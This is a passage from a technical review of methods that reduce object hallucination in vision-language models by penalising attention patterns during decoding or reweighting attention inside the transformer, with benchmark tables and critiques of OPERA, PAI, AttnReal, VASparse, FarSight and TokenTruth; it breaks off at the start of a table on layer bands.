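The pattern is not yet visible when the model has just written a summary token, because the token's column has only one entry. At a steady weight of 0.04, the product grows from 2 after one row to 8 after three. Huang and colleagues call this delay "hysteresis" and point out that the text may already contain the false object by the time the column stands out. Most of the errors Shukla and Kira counted came within five tokens after a sink token, when such a product would still be growing.

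A late penalty can still help if another beam contains a better text. For cases where all the candidates have the pattern, Huang and colleagues added a rollback, which they call retrospection-allocation. For each recent token, OPERA records which column had the largest product. If the same column is recorded at least 15 times, OPERA treats that column's token as the summary token, deletes everything after it, and picks a different next token from the candidates. The threshold, r = 15, is a number of positions rather than a value of φ because the size of φ varies from model to model.

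For example, suppose the full stop is the 40th generated token and its column has the largest product for each of tokens 41 to 55. OPERA goes back to the full stop, deletes everything after it, and chooses a different next word. If the text had continued with "There", it might now continue with "The". The deleted text may mention objects that are in the image as well as ones that aren't, since the rule doesn't check the text against the image.

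Two further rules keep the search from looping indefinitely. A rollback normally can't go to an earlier position than the previous one. Once the search has rolled back to the same token the maximum of β = 5 times, it goes one token further back.

Rollback can also end repetition. In their supplement, Huang and colleagues show MiniGPT-4 describing an oven and then repeating the same sentence about its clean, white interior over and over. The attention map has columns at regular intervals. With OPERA, the description stops after its first sentence. In this case the columns are a sign of a real fault, and ending the text is a good remedy.

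When OPERA removes a doubtful object from a description, the model often describes something else instead. With ordinary beam search, LLaVA-1.5 described a bowl of bananas, nuts and oatmeal, then mentioned a bottle, a cup and a book on the table. With OPERA, it left out those last three objects and described how the bananas were arranged in the bowl.

### Results on long descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested four models with 7 billion parameters on 500 COCO images, asking for a detailed description of at most 512 tokens. The table shows CHAIR-S, the percentage of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image.

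| Model | Greedy decoding | Beam search | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra | 55.8 | 50.4 | 36.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 | 55.6 | 46.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 26.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 44.6 |

Shikra improved the most, with the number of captions containing a false object falling from 252 with beam search to 181 with OPERA. For LLaVA-1.5, the number fell from 244 to 223 out of 500, but greedy decoding had 225, so OPERA did little more than reverse the increase caused by beam search. OPERA did lower LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-I, the share of object mentions that were false, to 12.8 percent, compared with 14.7 percent for greedy decoding and 13.9 percent for beam search.

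With a cap of 64 tokens, OPERA's advantage for LLaVA-1.5 is clearer. CHAIR-S was 20.6 with greedy decoding, 18.8 with beam search and 14.2 with OPERA. If errors build up as the text accumulates summary tokens, OPERA should gain more over beam search on long captions than on short ones. It did for InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, whose gain rose from 6.0 points with the short cap to 14.2 with the long one, but not for LLaVA-1.5, whose gain went from 4.6 to 4.2. CHAIR-S counts a caption only once however many errors it has, which may hide some improvement later in the caption.

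Other researchers have since run OPERA on LLaVA-1.5 with 500 COCO images and the same cap of 512 tokens. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* reports a CHAIR-S of 44.6 for OPERA and 47.2 for greedy decoding. *Attention to details, logits to truth* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2026) reports 45.6 for OPERA, 53.0 for greedy decoding and 55.6 for beam search. OPERA's score is quite stable, but its advantage over greedy decoding ranges from 0.4 to 7.4 points across the three comparisons because the greedy baseline varies.

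CHAIR counts only objects, so Huang and colleagues also checked number, colour, position and activity by having GPT-4 compare each sentence with detailed human descriptions of regions in the image. They report that in one comparison OPERA reduced the share of hallucinated sentences by about 30 percent relative to greedy decoding. In a separate test, GPT-4V, a version that accepts images as input, rated OPERA's captions up to 27.5 percent higher for correctness than captions from beam search.

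### Penalty, rollback and settings

Huang and colleagues also tested the penalty and the rollback separately. These are the CHAIR-S results:

| Method | Shikra | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 50.4 | 55.6 | 30.6 | 48.8 |
| Rollback only | 46.8 | 50.0 | 27.3 | 46.4 |
| Penalty only | 41.8 | 48.2 | 27.4 | 45.2 |
| Penalty and rollback | 36.2 | 46.4 | 26.2 | 44.6 |

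The penalty helps more than the rollback for every model except MiniGPT-4, where they help about equally. Adding the rollback to the penalty improves Shikra by 5.6 points, but LLaVA-1.5 by only 0.6 points, or three captions.

With the penalty alone, Shikra's CHAIR-I rose from 13.3 to 13.9, although its CHAIR-S fell by 8.6 points. Fewer captions contained an error, but a larger share of the objects mentioned were false. This could happen if the captions named fewer objects, or if the errors were concentrated in fewer captions. With both components, CHAIR-I fell to 12.1.

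The researchers then varied one setting at a time. Each row lists the CHAIR-S scores for LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra in the same order as the values tried, with the default third.

| Setting | Values | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor σ | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 46.9, 47.8, 44.6, 47.5, 44.5 | 45.4, 41.2, 36.2, 35.4, 33.8 |
| Candidates per beam | 2, 3, 5, 8, 10 | 41.2, 43.8, 44.6, 49.0, 48.0 | 43.0, 39.4, 36.2, 33.3, 34.4 |
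| Penalty weight α | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5, 10 | 46.4, 46.4, 44.6, 47.6, 46.4 | 40.2, 35.6, 36.2, 39.2, 35.4 |
| Rollback threshold r | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 45.0, 45.3, 44.6, 45.6, 45.0 | 40.2, 36.0, 36.2, 37.0, 40.0 |

Huang and colleagues describe OPERA as generally robust to these settings, which is fair for Shikra, since it beat ordinary beam search by at least five points every time. The description is harder to accept for LLaVA-1.5, which scored worse than greedy decoding's 45.0 in 11 of the table's 17 distinct configurations (the default appears four times). Its scores also rise and fall with no clear trend as σ increases. At σ values of 45 and 55, on either side of the default, they are 47.8 and 47.5, only about a point better than beam search. The default result in this test is identical to the headline result, so the headline result is not an independent check on the choice of settings.

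Shikra, by contrast, improves steadily as σ rises. A higher σ lowers the weight above which a column's product grows, from 0.025 when σ is 40 to about 0.017 when it is 60. Raising σ from 50 to 60 also multiplies the product of a ten-row column by 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6. Huang and colleagues suggest that different models work best with different values because input length affects the size of the weights. LLaVA-1.5 spreads its attention over 576 image tokens, while MiniGPT-4 has only 32.

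The penalty weight α matters much less, even though it varies by a factor of 100. Exponential growth may explain this. If a column's product doubles with each token, reducing α to a tenth delays a penalty of a given size by only a little over three tokens.

The best number of candidates per beam differs between models. LLaVA-1.5 did best with two, and with eight it did no better than ordinary beam search. Shikra did best with eight. Huang and colleagues think that too few candidates leave the rollback without good alternatives, while too many let in words that don't fit the text. The number of beams may also matter. In Wei and Zhang's tests of OPERA, CHAIR-S was about 48 to 49 with one to four beams and 44.6 with five.

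On their code page, Huang and colleagues also offer a more efficient configuration with one candidate per beam and a rollback threshold of 25. With only one candidate, the penalty loses its most direct influence on the choice of words, because it can't favour one continuation of a beam over another. The results in the table do not apply to this configuration.

### Why short answers gain little

OPERA improves POPE scores only slightly. Huang and colleagues report the average F1 over the three splits:

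| Model | Greedy decoding | Beam search | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 85.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 80.0 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| Shikra | 81.1 | 82.5 | 82.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.5 | 70.3 | 73.3 |

With LLaVA-1.5, OPERA scores 3.2 points higher than greedy decoding, but 2.7 of those points come from beam search. Only MiniGPT-4 gained more than half a point from OPERA beyond the gain from beam search.

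Huang and colleagues attribute the small gains to short answers, typically ones like "Yes, there is a chair in the image". They say that OPERA has little effect on answers of fewer than ten tokens because the pattern has no time to form. POPE scores the "yes" or "no", which is usually the first word, so there is no earlier generated text. The window therefore contains only the candidate itself, and its column has a single entry. A rollback is also impossible, because no column can have the highest score 15 times in an answer of ten tokens.

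It is less clear why there is any gain at all. *Verb Mirage* (2024), a study of how vision-language models misdescribe actions, reports that OPERA's code rewards high attention to the image while the model generates its first ten tokens, a rule that does not appear in the OPERA paper's equations. This reward may explain the gain, since it could affect the whole answer to a POPE question, including the yes or no.

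Rewarding attention to the image would not help with every question. *Verb Mirage* measured the share of last-layer attention that goes to the image. When the correct answer was yes, models that answered wrongly tended to attend less to the image, so the reward might help. When the correct answer was no, they tended to attend more to it, so the reward could make matters worse. Multiple-choice questions showed no substantial difference. *Verb Mirage* offers this pattern as an explanation for OPERA's marginal or inconsistent effect.

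The gain on POPE also did not appear in a later test. Wang and colleagues re-ran OPERA on LLaVA-1.5 in 2026 and found an F1 of 83.55, compared with 85.30 for greedy decoding and 85.63 for beam search. Even OPERA's published 85.4 is slightly below 85.9, the average calculated from the LLaVA-1.5 developers' own results without OPERA. Differences in how researchers word the questions and run the test can evidently change the score by more than half a point.

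On their code page, Huang and colleagues report the results by split. With OPERA, LLaVA-1.5 recognised 88.8 percent of the present objects on every split, but its precision fell from 90.4 percent on the random split to 74.4 percent on the adversarial one. It answered yes to 59.7 percent of the adversarial questions, although yes was the correct answer to only half. Most of its remaining mistakes there were yes answers about absent objects that would have suited the scene. OPERA is supposed to counter this kind of association in longer text.

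### Later methods with a different score

Several researchers still rank candidates during generation but have changed what they measure. Wei and Zhang made the smallest change, keeping the penalty and rollback but reading attention from layer 12 instead of the last layer. An earlier layer may work better because, according to a finding cited by Huang and colleagues, language models gather information on a few tokens in shallow layers and use it for prediction in deep ones, so the last layer may show the pattern only at a late stage. Wei and Zhang report a CHAIR-S of 42.4, compared with 44.6 for OPERA, and a POPE score of 85.6, compared with 85.2. Both are improvements, but LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S moved by about three points when σ changed from 50 to 55, so an improvement of 2.2 points is weak evidence for the new layer.

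Other changes bring the image into the score. Yuan, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *HELPD*, objected that OPERA's window contains only generated text. In their attention maps, models attended strongly to the image even when they also over-trusted a generated token, and they wanted the score to reflect both. They calculate a second quantity, ψ, from attention to the image tokens, and use the combined penalty

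ρ = φ − βψ

In this formula, β is the sum of φ over the text so far divided by the sum of ψ, and is unrelated to OPERA's limit on rollbacks. Multiplying ψ by β puts it on the same scale as φ. A candidate's score drops when its attention concentrates on one generated token, but attention to the image offsets some of that drop. For instance, if φ is 6 and βψ is 4, the deduction is 2.

The printed formula for ψ multiplies together the weights on all the image tokens. With 576 tokens and a typical weight of 0.001, the product would be about 10 to the power of −1,728, which a computer would ordinarily round to zero. The accompanying text describes multiplying down the columns instead, as OPERA does, and the code probably follows that description. Yuan and colleagues also trained their models with feedback on hallucinations, so the overall gains, such as a rise in LLaVA-1.5's adversarial POPE F1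 from 80.81 to 81.15, can't be attributed to the new penalty alone.

Wang and colleagues dropped the penalty on generated text. Their visual beam search keeps five beams and rewards each one according to its latest token's attention to the image, averaged over a range of layers (5 to 26 for LLaVA-1.5). The reward is the same for every possible next word of a beam, so it can change the ranking of whole texts but can't make "trees" more likely than "cars" as the next word of the same text.

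Their complete method reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S to 25.0, compared with 45.6 for OPERA in the same test, but it also amplifies attention to relevant image tokens inside the model. The method of Liu, Zheng and Chen, which amplifies attention to the image but has no such reward in its beam search, reached 29.6. Most of the improvement over OPERA therefore probably comes from changing the attention rather than from ranking the beams differently. The reward also relies on the assumption that more attention to the image makes a text more reliable, which the comparisons of real and hallucinated objects at the same position do not support.

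Zohrabi and colleagues avoid that assumption by ranking candidates with their hallucination detector. Each candidate continues for a set number of tokens, then the detector estimates the probability that each object it mentions is in the image. The score combines the number of objects judged false or correct with the detector's confidence in those judgements. A parameter sets how much weight mentioning more objects receives. The search keeps the best candidate, discards the rest and repeats. Because the search scores text after the objects have appeared, it can reject a false object before the text continues, without waiting for a column of attention to build up.

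These scores can only choose among the texts that the model proposes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that OPERA fails when the model's bias is so strong that no suitable candidate exists, or when the model misperceives an object because of its shape, colour or low resolution. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* offers a rough test of how much there is to choose from. Its decoding method starts a sentence with each of the three most likely first words, completes each one greedily, and selects the sentence that a trained classifier rates most accurate. It then deletes that sentence if the rating is below a threshold.

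With a threshold of 0.6, this reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 47.2 to 27.0. Deleting sentences without choosing between alternatives reduced it to 28.8. Both versions scored 22.2 at a threshold of 0.7, and at 0.8 the version with a choice did slightly worse than deletion alone. The researchers found that the alternative sentences were too similar, because the model tended to follow the same template whatever the first word.

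## Lowering attention weights inside the transformer

OPERA penalizes the text that results from the model's attention without changing the attention itself. Other methods change the attention weights inside the model's layers, which changes the mix of information that goes into the next word. They don't need a set of candidates, so they work with greedy decoding as well as beam search. Some raise attention to the image and others lower attention to text, but these are often the same change.

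### Boosting the image and penalising everything else

Subtracting an amount δ from the attention score of every non-image token produces exactly the same weights as adding δ to the score of every image token. Softmax weights don't change when the same amount is added to every score. Adding δ to all the scores after the subtraction therefore leaves the weights unchanged, but it returns the non-image scores to their original values and leaves the image scores δ higher. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses this property of the softmax to work out which edits to a language model's internal vectors can affect its attention at all.

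If the image tokens together hold a share s of a head's attention, their new share is

s / (s + (1 − s)e^−δ)

The odds of attending to the image, s/(1 − s), grow by a factor of e^δ. *MORE* (2026) derives the same rule for an image generator and notes that every token keeps some weight, whereas a score of minus infinity would reduce a token's weight to zero.

| Image share before | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
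|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 45% |
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% |

When the image tokens' share of attention rises from 10 percent to 23 percent, each image token's weight grows by a factor of 2.3, and every other token keeps 85 percent of its weight. The proportions within each group stay the same, so a patch of empty wall gains by the same factor as the patch that shows the object, and the words of the user's request lose the same fraction as the punctuation.

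Some later methods try to avoid these side effects. *See Only When Needed* (2026) warns that boosting all image tokens may add noise from irrelevant regions, so its method boosts only patches that resemble the current token, and only when the model is uncertain. *Revealing and Enhancing Core Visual Regions* (2026) also boosts selected regions, and adds a correction to protect attention to the instructions. VAF, a comparison method in *Tell Model Where to Look* (2025), instead lowers attention to the instructions while raising attention to the image.

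A uniform cut has the same effect before or after the softmax, as long as the method renormalises the weights to sum to 1. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) shows that multiplying the weights of a group of tokens by a factor and renormalising is equivalent to adding the factor's logarithm to their scores. For example, halving all the non-image weights is the same as subtracting 0.69 from their scores, and it raises a 10 percent image share to 18 percent.

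*Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) seems to contradict this. It directed language models' attention to their instructions and found that changing the scores worked better than rescaling the weights, especially when the target share was high. But the two methods would have given identical results if the rescaling had kept the proportions within each group and renormalised the total, so the difference probably comes from how the rescaling was done.

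Penalising the text is equivalent to boosting the image only when the penalty covers all of the text. Suppose the start token holds 50 percent of a head's attention, the image 10 percent and the remaining text 40 percent. Subtracting 1 from the scores of the remaining text reduces its share to 20 percent, but most of the freed weight goes to the start token, which rises to 67 percent. The image rises to only 13 percent, compared with 23 percent if the penalty also covered the start token.

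They also differ when the size of the change depends on the original score or weight. For example, *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* describes AD-HH, which sets a selected head's text attention to zero if it exceeds 40 percent of the head's total and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Finally, a method can reduce text weights after the softmax without renormalising. The image tokens then keep their original weights, so the head passes on less information from the text but no more from the image.

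### PAI

Liu, Zheng and Chen designed a method called PAI, short for Pay Attention to Image, in response to text inertia. When the model generates a token, PAI takes that token's attention score A for each image token and replaces it, before the softmax, with

A + α|A|

The vertical bars denote the absolute value, so the rule never lowers a score. The strength α is 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.6 for Shikra and 0.2 for MiniGPT-4, which has only 32 image tokens. Since the softmax renormalises the result, every non-image token in a head loses the same fraction of its weight. The image tokens, however, do not all gain by the same factor. With α at 0.5, the rule has these effects:

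| Original score | New score | Factor applied before renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| −4 | −2 | 7.4 |

PAI keeps the image tokens' attention scores in the same order but changes the gaps between them. Among positive scores, it favours the tokens that already had the most attention, but among negative scores it favours those that had the least, because the lowest scores rise the most. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes PAI as amplifying attention to image tokens uniformly, and *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances* describes it as multiplying them by 1.5 before the softmax. The second description is right for positive scores, but multiplying a score of −4 by 1.5 would lower it to −6, whereas PAI raises it to −2.

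Negative scores also weaken one argument for the method. Some earlier techniques for editing attention heads first select the heads that seem trustworthy. Liu, Zheng and Chen consider this step unnecessary because PAI intervenes less on heads with lower attention values, which they regard as less trustworthy. This is true if "lower" means closer to zero, but heads with strongly negative image scores are among those PAI changes most.

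For example, suppose one head gives an image token a score of 0 and a text token a score of 2, and another head gives them −4 and −2. The difference is 2 in both cases, so both heads give the image token 12 percent of their attention. With α at 0.5, PAI leaves the first head unchanged but raises the image score in the second to −2, which increases the image token's share to 50 percent. The results differ because PAI's adjustment depends on how far the image score is from zero, while the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The argument could still hold in practice if weakly attending heads tend to have image scores near zero. Checking this would require the distribution of scores before the softmax.

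PAI leaves the earliest layers unchanged. Liu, Zheng and Chen found that the start token does not yet act as a clear attention sink there, which they attribute to these layers still encoding the meaning of the input. PAI therefore measures the similarity of the hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, and starts boosting attention to the image when this similarity suggests that the encoding has stabilised.

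After the last layer, PAI also subtracts a prediction that the model makes without the image. It multiplies the normal prediction by γ (1.1 by default) and subtracts γ − 1 times the text-only prediction. This step is a form of contrastive decoding, so PAI's overall results don't measure the effect of changing attention alone. *Tell Model Where to Look* separates the two effects by running PAI with and without the subtraction.

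Liu, Zheng and Chen varied α while keeping the subtraction fixed, which isolates the effect of the boost's strength. The table gives CHAIR-S for detailed descriptions, with the F1 score for mentioned objects in brackets. A dash means they stopped the test because the responses had become unbalanced.

| α | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without PAI | 46.2 (75.9) | 31.6 (69.4) | 56.2 (74.6) |
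| 0.1 | 47.4 (76.9) | 25.0 (69.9) | 56.4 (75.7) |
| 0.2 | 47.4 (76.9) | 21.2 (70.3) | 57.2 (75.2) |
| 0.4 | 42.4 (76.9) | 15.1 (67.4) | 55.2 (75.3) |
| 0.5 | 24.6 (74.7) | 5.4 (61.5) | 51.6 (75.8) |
| 0.6 | 7.8 (62.6) | – | 37.2 (76.7) |
| 0.7 | – | – | 14.4 (64.9) |

For LLaVA-1.5, PAI does almost nothing when α is 0.2 or lower. CHAIR-S falls by 18 points between 0.4 and 0.5, and the F1 score collapses at 0.6. The exponential in the softmax may explain why the useful range is so narrow. For an image token with a score of 8, each increase of 0.1 in α multiplies its unnormalised weight by 2.2, and the changes accumulate over many layers. A setting that works for one model could easily be too weak or too strong for another.

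The subtraction seems to matter little for LLaVA-1.5. With α at 0.1, the model hallucinated slightly more than without PAI, even though the subtraction was active. CHAIR-S also stayed between 23.4 and 25.0 when γ was raised from 1.1 to 2.0 at the default α. In MiniGPT-4, however, the same increase in γ reduced CHAIR-S from 21.2 to 8.4 and the F1 score from 70.3 to 64.3.

Liu, Zheng and Chen also tested a uniform boost by adding 1.0 to every image score, following Prompt Highlighter, a method that lets users mark the part of the input the model should emphasise. This increased hallucination, raising CHAIR-S from 46.2 to 52.8 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and from 44.0 to 46.6 for the 13-billion-parameter version. PAI reduced it to 23.4 and 33.0 respectively. The researchers conclude that a boost should follow the original scale of attention.

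That conclusion goes further than the test allows. They tried only one strength of uniform boost, whereas PAI adds more than 1.0 to any score above 2 or below −2 and also uses the text-only subtraction. A fairer comparison would adjust both methods to give the image the same share of attention. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the premise that hallucination comes from giving the image too little attention, because adding 1.0 raises an image share of 10 percent to 23 percent and did not help.

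### AttnReal: from generated text to the image

The other methods target excess attention in more specific places. *Attention Reallocation* introduces AttnReal, which takes weight from the generated text. The method is based on a measurement in Qwen2-VL showing that, as a description gets longer, the generated text receives a larger share of the attention and the image receives a smaller one.

AttnReal changes attention weights after the softmax. It treats a generated token as a sink if the token's weight is more than T/n, where n is the number of tokens in the sequence. T is 1 by default, so every generated token with above-average weight is a sink. AttnReal multiplies the weights of these tokens by α, a number below 1, and divides the freed weight equally among the image tokens. The weights still sum to 1, so they don't need to be renormalised, and the weights of the system prompt, the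 user's request and the other generated tokens don't change.

Suppose the sinks in the generated text receive 40 percent of a head's attention and the image receives 10 percent. With α at 0.7, the sinks' share falls to 28 percent and the image's rises to 22 percent. In one of the paper's examples, an image shows a car and a building but no people. Without AttnReal, "people" has the highest logit. As α falls, the logit for "people" drops and those for "car" and "building" rise, until "car" overtakes "people" at 0.7.

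Dividing the freed weight equally reduces a relevant patch's share of the attention within the image. Suppose that one of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image patches holds half of the image's original 10 percent because it shows the relevant object. It receives only 0.02 percentage points of the freed weight, which raises it from 5 percent to 5.02 percent, and its share of the attention within the image falls from a half to less than a quarter. Adding a constant to the image scores until the image held 22 percent would have raised the patch to 11 percent. AttnReal mostly adds a faint average of the whole picture. This may help if the model needs a general reminder of the scene, but it seems less suited to correcting a misreading of a particular patch.

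AttnReal has no other component, so its overall results directly measure the effect of reallocating attention. With LLaVA-1.5 and greedy decoding, one setting reduced CHAIR-S from 47.0 to 30.6 and raised the F1 score from 77.1 to 78.3. A stronger setting reduced CHAIR-S to 23.0 with an F1 of 77.3. These settings somewhat favour AttnReal, because the researchers chose them to match the CHAIR or F1 scores of competing methods.

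The threshold T had little effect, with values of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 all producing a similar trade-off between CHAIR and F1 as α fell. It remains unclear whether the improvement comes from taking attention away from the text or from giving it to the image. The answer isn't obvious because, as described earlier, other researchers reduced hallucination by increasing attention to generated text. Taking the same weight from the text and distributing it proportionally among all other tokens would help distinguish between these explanations.

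Like OPERA, AttnReal depends on earlier generated text, and *Attention Reallocation* lists very short responses as a limitation.

### VASparse: a penalty on text sinks

Zhuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the top 1 percent of tokens received over 98 percent of the attention in most layers of LLaVA-1.5. These attention sinks were mainly text tokens, such as the start token and full stops. Their method, VASparse, combines a penalty on the sinks with token pruning to save computation and a form of contrastive decoding.

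The penalty changes each token's score A before the softmax to

(1 + β)A − βwA

Here β is 0.1, and w measures how much attention the token has received from later tokens. To calculate w, VASparse adds up this attention for each token and puts the totals through a softmax, which exaggerates the differences between them. If two tokens have totals of 20 and 18 and the rest are much lower, their values of w are 0.88 and 0.12. When one total is much higher than the rest, that token's w is close to 1 and every other w is close to 0.

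The strongest sink then keeps its original score, and every other score grows by 10 percent. If the sink has a score of 6 and an image token has a score of 2, the image token's score rises to 2.2 and its weight relative to the sink grows by 22 percent. The softmax renormalises the weights, so the freed attention goes to all text and image tokens whose scores rose.

As with PAI, negative scores reverse the intended effect. If the image token's score is −2, VASparse lowers it to −2.2, and the token loses 18 percent of its weight relative to the sink. The penalty takes attention from a sink only to the extent that the competing tokens have positive scores. If no token has yet accumulated much more attention than the others, w is small for all of them, so the formula multiplies every score by about 1.1 and further concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens.

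Zhuang and colleagues removed the penalty and kept the other two components. With output capped at 64 tokens, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S rose from 18.51 to 19.39 and its CHAIR-I from 5.82 to 6.32. MiniGPT-4's CHAIR-S rose from 30.19 to 31.04. These are averages of five runs, so the penalty probably helps, but by less than one point of CHAIR-S. Removing the contrastive component instead raised LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S to 21.42, an increase more than three times as large.

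### FarSight: a place for surplus attention

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Far and Clearly*, proposed diverting the surplus attention that collects on sinks to harmless positions. Their method, FarSight, uses the positions of later tokens, which a language model normally blocks by setting their attention scores to minus infinity.

FarSight gives later positions finite scores instead of −∞. The next position has a score of −σ, the one after it −2σ, and so on, with σ set to 0.8. These positions, which Tang and colleagues call attention registers, take part in the softmax and absorb some of the attention. FarSight then sets their weights to zero, so no information comes from later tokens. It does not renormalise the remaining weights, so they sum to less than 1.

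In the example from the first section, an image token, "table" and a full stop had scores of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 9, 24 and 67 percent. With a long row of registers, the weights become 8, 23 and 62 percent, and the registers take the remaining 7 percent. All three tokens lose the same fraction of their weight, so the registers weaken the head's output without changing the proportions of the three tokens in it. The full stop still has about seven times as much weight as the image token.

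The registers can also absorb only a limited amount of attention. However many there are, together they add no more to the softmax than one extra token with a score of −0.2. If the full stop had a score of 8, they would absorb only 0.03 percent of the attention. FarSight therefore has the most effect on heads where every score is low and the least on heads where one sink has a very high score, even though it is meant to relieve the sinks.

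A further difficulty during generation is that the token the model processes to predict the next word has no registers. In the equations, the token at position i has n − i registers, where n is the length of the sequence, and this token is always the last one. In Tang and colleagues' analysis, the sum of the remaining weights likewise rises along the sequence and reaches 1 at the end. If the model computes each new token once and stores the result, as is usual, the registers change how it processes the image and the request but do not directly change the attention of the new tokens.

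The published pseudocode also multiplies every ordinary attention score by σ, a step that the equations leave out and that could affect new tokens. Multiplying scores of 0, 1 and 2 by 0.8 changes the weights to 12, 27 and 61 percent even without registers. This does move attention from the sink to the other tokens, and it works at the last position too. If the researchers ran the method as the pseudocode describes, some of the benefit may come from this flattening.

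Tang and colleagues compared different values for the registers. Relative to the ordinary mask, the decreasing scores reduced CHAIR-S from 48.0 to 41.6 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 50.2 to 44.8 for Video-LLaVA, a model that also accepts video. Constant values of 0 and 0.001 worked less well. The paper attributes this to registers with a value of 0 absorbing too little attention, but the formula implies the opposite. A hundred registers with a score of 0 would add 100 to the softmax's denominator, compared with at most 0.82 for the decreasing scores. The constant registers may have done worse because they absorbed too much attention. The comparison supports the choice of decreasing scores, but it does not separate the effect of the registers from that of the scaling.

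### TokenTruth: a penalty on image tokens?

In *TokenPenalty*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed TokenTruth to suppress irrelevant image tokens. They wanted to avoid removing attention from visual sinks directly, because VisSink, an earlier method that did so, helped with short answers but not with descriptions. In their comparison, VisSink raised LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 48.0 to 52.4. They attribute this to visual sinks helping the model understand the context, so they think a penalty should preserve some of the sinks' influence.

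TokenTruth first multiplies all attention scores by σ, which is 0.9 by default. It then subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between two tokens:

σA − m|j − i|

Here, i is the position of the attending token, j is the position of the token it attends to, and m is a slope that differs between heads. In a model with 32 heads per layer, the slopes range from 0.84 down to 0.004. Like FarSight, TokenTruth applies the softmax and then sets the weights on later positions to zero without renormalising.

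Taken literally, this formula would penalise the image heavily. The image tokens come near the start of the sequence, far from the end of a long caption. At a distance of 500 tokens, the head with the steepest slope would subtract about 420 from an image token's score, leaving it almost no attention. Even the head with the gentlest slope would multiply the token's weight by 0.14 before renormalising. This would worsen the fading of attention to the image that the method is supposed to counteract.

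The published code instead sets the distance to zero for all earlier tokens, so the penalty applies only to later positions. These positions then work like FarSight's registers, with a different slope for each head. The last token has no later positions, so the only direct change to its attention is the multiplication of its scores by 0.9. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, this raises the lowest weight from 9 to 10.5 percent and reduces the highest from 67 to 64 percent.

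Neither version's penalty depends on whether an image token is relevant. The equation penalises distance, while the code takes weight from the highest-scoring tokens, even if one of them is an image token showing the object the model is describing. TokenTruth may still reduce hallucination by spreading attention more evenly, and Zhang and colleagues report a CHAIR-S of 39.4 for LLaVA-1.5, down from 48.0. But that result is not evidence that suppressing irrelevant image tokens works.

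The TokenTruth ablation varies only σ and uses only general benchmarks. On MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, LLaVA-1.5 scored 64.3 without TokenTruth. With it, the model scored 65.3 at σ = 0.9, 65.2 at 0.8 and 64.7 at 0.7. A run with σ at 1 would have shown how much the distance penalty contributes without the scaling.

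## Which layers and heads receive the penalty

The language model in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a method that changes attention can act on any of 1,024 heads. A change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer, while a change in the last layer affects only the final step before the logits. Within a layer, some heads attend mostly to the image and others mostly to the text, so the same cut in text attention might remove a false association in one head and damage the wording in another.

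### Where image information enters object words

*Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* located the relevant layers by having LLaVA-1.5 describe 2,000 COCO photographs. The researchers measured the share of each head's attention that went to the image when the model named an object. For objects really in the picture, this share was high throughout layers 5 to 26 (counting from 0). They then used the logit lens to see how strongly each layer's attention output favoured the right word. Layers 5 to 18 contributed little to the word's probability, and layers 19 to 26 contributed much more.

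Applying the logit lens to the image tokens gave the same division. In layers 5 to 18 it produced words that had little to do with the patches, but in layers 19 to 26 the words matched them. The researchers conclude that the model carries image information to the object word in the first band and interprets it in the second. The logit lens may miss meaning in the first band, however, because it uses the output layer, which normally works on vectors from the last layer. A vector in layer 10 could represent "bus" in a form that the output layer can't decode.

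The researchers also trained small detectors to tell real objects from hallucinated ones using the image attention of every head in a band of layers. The AUROC was 89.6 percent for layers 0 to 4, 90.2 percent for layers 5 to 18, 87.3 percent for layers 19 to 26 and 84.3 percent for layers 27 to 31. The data pool words from all positions in the caption, so the position effect that Zohrabi and colleagues found may account for some of the detectors' performance. Because of this, and because the differences between bands are small, detection performance is a weak guide to which layers a method should intervene in.

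### Changing one band at a time

A better test is to change the attention in one band and leave the others alone. The method in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* raises the attention scores of image tokens before the softmax. For each image token, it averages the absolute values of the token's scores across all heads in a layer, multiplies the average by 0.5, and adds the result to the token's score in every head. An image token therefore gets a large boost when it has large absolute scores in many heads.

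Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration*, replaced the average with the median, which a few extreme heads can't distort. The boost to a head's score now depends on how far its absolute score is from the median, rising from almost nothing close to the median to the full amount at one standard deviation or more. The boost is also larger for patches on which the heads disagree most.

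The table shows what each method did to LLaVA-1.5's captions when applied to one band, with a cap of 512 tokens.

| Layers changed | *Devils in Middle Layers*, CHAIR-S | *Devils in Middle Layers*, F1 | Xu and colleagues, CHAIR-S | Xu and colleagues, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
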